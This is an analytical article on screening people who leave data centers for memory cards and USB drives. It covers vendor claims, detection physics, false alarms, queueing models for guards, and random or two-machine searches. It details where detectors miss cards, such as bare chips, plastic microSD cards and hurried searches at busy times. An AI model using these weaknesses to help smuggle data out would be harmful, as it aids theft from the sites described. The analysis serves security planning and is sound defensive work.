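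A vendor has to test SD and microSD cards separately, because a scanner that finds one may miss the other. At the scanner's resolution of about 2 mm, an SD card covers some 190 resolution cells and a microSD card about 41. A microSD card can produce a dark outline on skin at 75 GHz, which could partly offset its smaller size. An SD card is twice as thick, so it shifts the reflected wave by about a full wavelength and may produce hardly any outline.

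Rohde & Schwarz says its scanners reduce manual searches to "an absolute minimum" but gives no number. The company and two partners run a laboratory that tests selected technologies under realistic conditions, and memory card results from that laboratory would be much more useful than this claim.

**CEIA** designed the magnetic half of its portal to detect phones, including miniature ones with little metal. It says the same sensor finds magnetized items such as smartwatches. Detecting phones this way is plausible because their speakers contain small magnets. A memory card has no magnet and at most a trace of nickel, so the sensor has almost nothing to detect. The other half of the portal complies with the NIJ 0601.02 standard, which does not include tests for storage media.

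CEIA recommends the portal for data-sensitive meeting rooms, where phones could be used to record conversations and photograph screens. On its page *Data Center Security Screening & Access Control*, CEIA also suggests screening for "restricted electronics and devices" but doesn't name any. A buyer could easily assume that the phrase includes memory cards.

**Metrasens** advertises a detector that finds USB flash drives as well as phones. Based on the earlier estimates, this is probably true for some drives but not for those with weakly magnetic plugs, and Metrasens does not distinguish between them. It also does not list memory cards among the items detected, which is consistent with those estimates. A site considering the detector should test it with several models of USB drive, including the least magnetic one available.

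Rapiscan is the only one of these vendors whose portal is said to find memory chips, but "chip" can mean anything from a bare memory chip, with almost no metal, to a processor with a metal lid weighing several grams. The notice does not specify which kind the portal finds, or whether it can find a single chip or only several together.

The same notice claims that the portal finds pieces of razor blade, but Paulter warned nine years earlier that a portal that sensitive would alarm constantly. Detectors may have improved since then, or the claim may hold only at a quiet site and with the blade at a favorable angle. Compliance with NIJ 0601.02 doesn't confirm the claim, because that standard has no razor blade test for portals.

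**Orion** combines identity checks, biometrics, weapons detection, "digital-media detection" and protection against tailgating in one room. Milburn lists Rohde & Schwarz's American branch among the partners, so one of its scanners may detect the media, but the article does not say so. If one does, the room would be no better at finding a card than that scanner.

Covert tests found guards ignoring alarms, a weakness that automation could still fix. An inner door that stayed locked until someone had resolved the alarm would make it harder to get through by mistake. But someone still has to find the card after the scanner marks a spot. If no guard is nearby, the operator needs a plan for who will search and how quickly.

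### The best case for the vendors

Most of the discouraging evidence comes from airports, courthouses and prisons, and vendors can fairly object that a data center can control conditions more tightly. Rapiscan recommended its portal for mints, jewelry factories and electronics plants, where an employer can tell staff what to wear and what to leave outside. A sponsored article hosted by Bisnow quotes similar advice for data center visitors, who will go through a metal detector on the way in and out and so should leave phones and smartwatches in the car.

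Strict divestment makes screening easier. If nobody may carry electronics, a scanner doesn't have to distinguish a memory card from a phone or a key fob, because any unexplained object justifies a search. Work clothes without pockets, buttons or thick seams would remove many shapes that look like a card. Supplying these clothes would be practical because, according to the title of Wong's article, only one percent of Google's employees get to visit a data center.

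A fixed site can also tune its machines to a short list of objects by buying the actual memory cards and USB sticks, training the software on them, and choosing a threshold for them instead of for knives. People can also stand still for longer than they do in an ordinary portal, which reduces random noise. A well-run data center may therefore be able to do much better than published results for airport scanners suggest.

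The argument for divestment is strongest for millimeter-wave scanners looking for cards under clothing. It is weaker for metal detectors, because the body also produces a signal, which can be larger than a card's and remains after divestment. After strict divestment, a walk-through detector has a reasonable chance of finding a USB stick with a metal plug, but it could still miss a plastic microSD card because signals vary from one body to the next.

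Hardware technicians are the hardest group to fit into this best case. They may need to carry tools, spare parts and storage devices through the same door, and they have the most direct access to memory chips in the servers. A site could keep the tools inside and send parts through a separate inspected route, so that technicians carry nothing through the checkpoint. Tuning also needs regular updates. Rohde & Schwarz describes detecting new types of device as an "ongoing struggle", and a site's list of USB sticks and SD cards would not cover bare memory chips.

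Vendors could test this case without revealing how their machines work. If a machine found a plastic microSD card in 29 out of 29 independent passes, or 45 out of 46, the result would support a detection rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence. The Energy Department requires the same figure for its perimeter sensors. The vendor would also have to report how often the machine alarmed on people without cards at the same settings. A buyer can put both requirements in the purchase contract, with separate passes for each object on the site's list.

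## Queues and false alarms at a shift change

A purchase contract that requires a detection rate also has to limit false alarms, because each one occupies a guard and makes other people wait. These delays and demands on guards are greatest at the end of a shift. Suppose 240 people leave a computing site in 15 minutes, or 16 a minute, and every alarm leads to a 90-second secondary search. The number of guards this site needs depends much more on the false alarm rate than on how fast people can walk through a machine. The clearing rates and search times below come from airports and stadiums, where guards look mainly for weapons and explosives, so applying them to storage media is an inference.

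### What the NIJ throughput figure measures

Paulter's walk-through standard, NIJ 0601.02, includes a throughput test. A robot pushes two objects through the portal together: a replica handgun and the test object that gave the weakest signal in its size class. It leaves the handgun on the far side, waits 2 seconds and brings the other object back alone. As long as the portal sounds an alarm on the return pass, the tester repeats the sequence, shortening the wait by 0.1 seconds each time. The tester does this at three heights, takes the longest wait at which the portal missed the object and adds 0.1 seconds. Dividing 60 seconds by the result gives the throughput in people per minute.

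For example, if the longest wait that led to a miss is 0.4 seconds, the throughput is 60/0.5, or 120 people a minute. The 0.5 seconds is the time the detector needs to recover from a strong signal before it can detect a weak one, and excludes the second that each pass takes at the test speed. A portal retuned for memory cards would need a new test, because a card's much weaker signal would probably take longer to stand out after a strong one.

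The formula cannot give a low figure. A portal that misses the object after the first wait of 2 seconds is still rated at 60/2.1, or about 29 people a minute. That is nearly twice the 16 a minute in the example, so by this measure one portal could always handle the shift change.

The steps before and after each pass through the detector slow a real checkpoint, and the NIJ figure doesn't include any of them. The *Public Venue Security Screening Guide* (2021), from the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency CISA, has the guard first ask whether people have removed all their metal, then send them through one at a time. Anyone who sets off an alarm may go through again. If the alarm repeats, a guard checks the person with a wand and may ask permission for a pat-down.

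### Clearing rates and search times

Janssen, van der Sommen and colleagues (2020) timed 2,277 passengers from camera footage at Rotterdam The Hague Airport, where each lane had a portal and a baggage X-ray machine. Lanes cleared between 44 and 156 people an hour in their busiest 45 minutes (*Data-Driven Analysis of Airport Security Checkpoint Operations*). Leone and Das cite about 200 an hour as the official figure for a US lane (*Operating Characteristics of Passenger Screening Processes*).

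The main source on body scanners that require people to stand still in a set pose is ACI World's *Passenger Screening* (2019), a guide from the airports' trade association that draws on reports from its members. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Patron Screening Best Practices Guide* (2016) gives planning examples for stadiums that assume 9 seconds per person for a portal and 16 seconds for a wand. Defense Daily's *TSA's Initial Checkpoint CT Systems Fell Short of Requirements, IG Says* reports an inspector general's finding that the first 300 computed tomography baggage scanners averaged 170 items an hour, below the required 200.

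The last column gives the number of machines or lanes needed for 16 people a minute, which is 960 an hour.

| Equipment | Cleared per hour | Kind of evidence | Needed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal alone | 400 | planning example | 3 |
| Wand as the main check | 225 | planning example | 5 |
| Portal and baggage X-ray, Rotterdam | 115 on average in standard lanes | timed passengers | 9 |
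| Portal and baggage X-ray, US | about 200 | official figure | 5 |
| Early pose-and-scan body scanner | 120–240 | airports' reports | 4–8 |
| Newer pose-and-scan body scanner | over 350 | airports' reports | 3 |
| Portal, then a body scanner for those who set it off | over 550 | some airports' reports | 2 |
| CT baggage scanner | 170 items | inspector general | 6, at one item each |

The wand figure is far too optimistic for memory cards. Scanning the whole body with a wand takes at least a minute by the earlier estimate, so the site would need 16 guards to do it.

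Walk-through body scanners could be faster, since nobody has to stop and pose. Rohde & Schwarz advertises one for data centers, the QPS Walk2000, and says that people need to take off little or no outerwear. But the company gives no clearing rate on its data center page, and it advertises a different model, the QPS201, for finding storage media.

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security warns in its *Venue Managers Guide for Evaluating Patron Screening (Metal Detectors) Solutions* (2022) that advertised rates may not hold in real conditions. It adds that higher-throughput systems prioritize magnetic metals and larger objects such as guns. Their speed is therefore irrelevant to a search for memory cards.

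Even a fast scanner also stands idle if people take too long to get ready for it. In an example from ACI World's guide, a scanner takes 21 seconds per person, but people may need longer than that to empty their pockets and load their trays. According to the guide, this is why several airports screened only about 120 people an hour.

Search times vary even more than clearing rates. In Rotterdam, the average pat-down took between 12 and 35 seconds, depending on the type of passenger, and the average bag check between 41 and 81 seconds. Leone and Das, using data from US airports, found that searching a bag by hand took about 197 seconds on average, testing it for traces of explosives about 139 seconds, and looking at an X-ray image about 7 seconds.

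The example allows 90 seconds, longer than an airport pat-down, because someone who has already emptied their pockets has no item to show that would explain the alarm. The guard has to keep looking for a card that probably isn't there. Janssen and colleagues note that young airport passengers, who had the shortest pat-downs, often quickly identified the item that had set off the portal.

### How many guards the alarms keep busy

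With a false alarm rate of 20%, which is about the NIJ standard's limit for harmless items, 3.2 people a minute need a search. Each search takes 1.5 minutes, so the alarms keep 4.8 guards busy on average. That number would fall to 0.48 with a rate of 2% and rise to 13 with the 54% measured in Hamburg.

These averages do not include waiting, which occurs because alarms sometimes come close together. Leone and Das model each inspection station as a queue with a single server. In the version of this model with several guards, the average wait is C × s/(c − a), where s is the average search time, c is the number of guards on duty and a is the average number busy. C is the probability that a person who sets off an alarm finds every guard busy. It equals A/(A + S), where A is (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a) and S is the sum of aᵏ/k! for k from 0 to c − 1.

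The formula assumes that alarms occur at random at a steady average rate and that any guard can search anyone. It also assumes that search times follow an exponential distribution, with many short searches and a few very long ones, and that the queue has had time to settle.

| False alarm rate | Guards on duty | Average wait for a search |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 6.8 minutes |
| 20% | 6 | 39 seconds |
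| 20% | 7 | 11 seconds |
| 2% | 1 | 83 seconds |
| 2% | 2 | 6 seconds |

Five guards are barely enough, so the queue would take hours to reach its long-run average. In a 15-minute rush that starts with no queue, the average wait would be shorter than 6.8 minutes. With fewer than five guards, the formula does not apply because the queue keeps growing. Three guards can complete 30 of the 48 searches in 15 minutes, so 18 people are still waiting when the rush ends, and the last of them waits about nine minutes.

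Many sites require a guard of the same sex for a pat-down, so the assumption that any guard can search anyone often fails. If three of the six guards search only men and three search only women, and the alarms divide equally, the average wait rises from 39 to 97 seconds. If three quarters of the alarms come from men, the three male guards have enough work for 3.6 people and fall behind.

Bags could double the workload. Leone and Das found that about 9% of items at large US airports needed a secondary inspection. If everyone leaving the example site carried one bag, and guards searched 9% of them for 197 seconds each, these searches alone would occupy 4.7 guards. Banning bags from the controlled area removes this work.

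The site needs an enclosed waiting area and someone to supervise it, in addition to the guards who search people. Someone who has set off an alarm with a card in a pocket has a reason to drop the card or pass it to a colleague before a guard is free.

### One real alarm in 2,200

Suppose that one in every 10,000 people leaving carries a memory card, and that the machine detects 90% of carriers. Over 10,000 exits, it will produce an average of 0.9 real alarms. If the false alarm rate is 20%, it will also produce about 2,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 2,200 will be real. If the false alarm rate is 2%, about one in 220 will be real.

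If one person in 10,000 carries a card, guards at the example site would find one about once in 46 shift changes. With 48 false alarms at each shift change, they would spend around 56 hours between finds searching people who had nothing. One in 10,000 may be a high estimate for deliberate theft. If the true figure is one in a million, only one alarm in about 220,000 is real.

A guard who has cleared hundreds of false alarms may become less suspicious, like an X-ray operator who rarely finds a card, and a long queue gives the guard a reason to hurry. Leone and Das describe an observational study by Marin and colleagues (2007) in which airport X-ray screeners worked faster on laptops when the queue was longer. The screeners' probability of detection for laptops fell significantly, and they were also worse at clearing harmless ones. This matters to a computing site because a laptop is one of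 the hardest places to find a memory card.

Hurrying also makes the checkpoint look more efficient. If guards cut each search from 90 to 45 seconds, searches occupy only 2.4 guards at a time on average, and most of the queue disappears. But if the hurried guards find only half of the cards that set off an alarm, the checkpoint stops 45% of carriers instead of 90%. Managers would notice the shorter queue immediately but would need blind tests to discover the missed cards.

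Some checkpoints deliberately relax their screening when a queue forms. ACI World describes airports that normally send everyone to the body scanner but use the metal detector when the line gets too long. *Venue Public Security & Stadium Access Security* (Roberts, 2017) presents a simulator for planning stadium entrances, with an option to change the type of inspection once the queue reaches a set length. This may be sensible when a crowd would otherwise be stuck outside a stadium. But employees at a data center would soon learn that screening is weakest at the busiest time, so a data center should keep the same procedure and let people wait.

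### Comparing the remedies

The table applies each remedy to the shift change described above. It assumes that one person in 10,000 carries a card, that each machine detects 90% of cards and has a 20% false alarm rate unless the row gives a different one, and that guards find the card whenever an alarm is real. The fourth column gives the smallest number of guards that, according to the queue formula, keeps the average wait for a search under a minute.

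| Arrangement | Searches | Guards busy on average | Guards needed | Searches per card found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 48 | 4.8 | 6 | 2,200 |
| Special clothing, 5% false alarms | 12 | 1.2 | 2 | 560 |
| Departures spread over an hour | 48 | 1.2 | 2 | 2,200 |
| 60 people admitted instead of 240 | 12 | 1.2 | 2 | 2,200 |
| Random full searches of 5%, no machine | 12 | 4.0 | 6 | 11,000 |
| Two machines, search if both alarm | 10 | 1.0 | 2 | 490 |
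| Two machines, search if either alarms | 86 | 8.6 | 10 | 3,600 |

**Clothing** without pockets or metal reduces false alarms, which saves work and makes each alarm more likely to be real. The 5% figure is an assumption. Sweat, buttons and folds caused nearly three quarters of the false alarms in Hamburg, so clothing could remove at most about three quarters of them there, and it would not stop people sweating. Clothing helps less with a portal, because the body's own signal remains.

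Items left in pockets can set off a body scanner even if they contain no metal. The *Traveler's Guide* tells passengers to take everything out of their pockets before a scan, including non-metallic items, and ACI World lists paper tickets and handkerchiefs among the causes of unnecessary alarms. In one airport's trial of several scanners, an extra employee who prepared passengers for the scan raised throughput by 15% on average. Staff who go through the same checkpoint every day should need less help than passengers, especially if their clothes have no pockets.

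Staggered shifts reduce the number of guards needed at once but not the total amount of searching. Two guards working for an hour use 120 minutes of paid time, compared with 90 minutes for six guards working for 15 minutes. Staggering helps only if the guards have no other work outside the rush, or if the site cannot find six guards.

Staggering also depends on people keeping to their times. If the site releases 60 people every 15 minutes and each group arrives within five minutes, the searches keep 3.6 guards busy during those five minutes, compared with 1.2 if arrivals were spread evenly over the 15 minutes. *Robust Management of Airport Security Queues Considering Passenger Non-compliance with Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) studies this problem for airport passengers with assigned arrival slots and allows for passengers who ignore their slots. An employer has more control than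 an airport because it decides when each shift ends.

**Admitting fewer people** reduces both the peak and the total. If 60 people enter instead of 240, they cause 12 false alarms instead of 48, and 180 fewer people have an opportunity to take a card out. The share of alarms that are real stays the same unless the people who lose access are more or less likely to carry cards than those who keep it. Less work can be done inside the controlled area, so this remedy suits sites where most staff can do their jobs outside it.

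A separate lane for slow cases may help alongside any of these measures. Janssen and colleagues found that people who took unusually long to load their trays often delayed those behind them. When the airport sent families, inexperienced older passengers and people with reduced mobility to their own lane, the two lanes together averaged 133 and 146 people per lane per hour on two mornings. Standard lanes averaged 115, although four of them exceeded both trial averages. A computing site could try the same with technicians carrying tools and staff with metal implants.

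### Random full searches

In a random full search, a computer selects people and guards search them thoroughly, whether or not a machine has sounded an alarm. Suppose the site selects 5% of the people leaving, each search takes five minutes, and guards find 90% of the cards on the people they search. The resulting twelve searches keep four guards busy on average, almost as many guards as the 48 shorter searches after false alarms do.

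If the site searches a share r of people and a search of someone carrying a card finds it with probability d, the chance of catching a carrier within n trips is 1 − (1 − rd)ⁿ.

| Share searched | 1 trip | 10 trips | 50 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 17% | 60% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 37% | 90% |
| 20% | 18% | 86% | over 99.9% |

Random searches are a reasonable defense against someone who takes out a little data every week, but a weak one against a single theft. One card can hold a large model's weights, so a thief may need only one trip. The small chance of a search may still deter an employee who would lose their career if caught, though nobody has measured that effect for storage media.

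The formula also sets a minimum standard for machines. To be better than random selection, a portal must alarm more often for people with a card than for people without one. A portal that alarms for 20% of both groups is no better than selecting 20% of people at random. Some portals may be close to this point because a card's signal is so weak.

The choice of whom to search has to be unpredictable. CISA advises that guards should have no part in it and recommends using a computer. It also accepts fixed rules, such as searching every tenth person, but an employee could count the people ahead and change places. A computer can prevent this by making a new random draw for each person once they reach the front of the line. Guards also need regular practice at full searches, since some airports noticed that these became less effective after staff switched to checking only the spots a scanner marked.

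### Two machines in series

A site with two machines can search people who set off both, or people who set off either. If the machines' errors are independent, searching only after two alarms reduces the false alarm rate from 20% to 4%, but also reduces the detection rate from 90% to 81%. Searching after either alarm raises the detection rate to 99% and the false alarm rate to 36%, which would require ten guards at the shift change.

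ACI World describes airports that use the first arrangement, in which people who set off a metal detector then go through a body scanner. In the example, only 192 people an hour would need the scanner, so one fast machine might be enough. But anyone who carries a card through the portal without setting it off never reaches the scanner, so this order is a bad choice for a site whose portal was built to find guns. If the portal detects 20% of cards and the scanner detects 90%, the two together detect at most 20%, or 18% if their results are independent.

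The two machines' results are unlikely to be independent, because what hides a card from one often hides it from the other. A bare memory chip has almost no metal for a portal to detect, and it reflects millimeter waves almost as skin does. A card inside a metal-cased device is hard for both machines to find. Suppose 80% of cards are in places where both machines always find them, and 20% are in places where each machine independently finds half. Each machine detects 90% of cards overall, but searching after either alarm misses 5% of cards, instead of the 1% expected if the results were fully independent.

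The portal and the scanner can also give false alarms for the same person. A metal button may set off the portal and appear as an unexplained spot in the scanner's image. If the same 20% of people set off both machines, requiring two alarms does not reduce the number of searches.

Machines with different weaknesses make a better pair, such as a millimeter-wave scanner and, where the yearly dose limit allows it, a transmission X-ray scanner. To measure how much a second machine adds, a site can send the same test cards through both and record both results for each pass. Even accurate detection rates from each vendor don't show how often both machines miss the same card.
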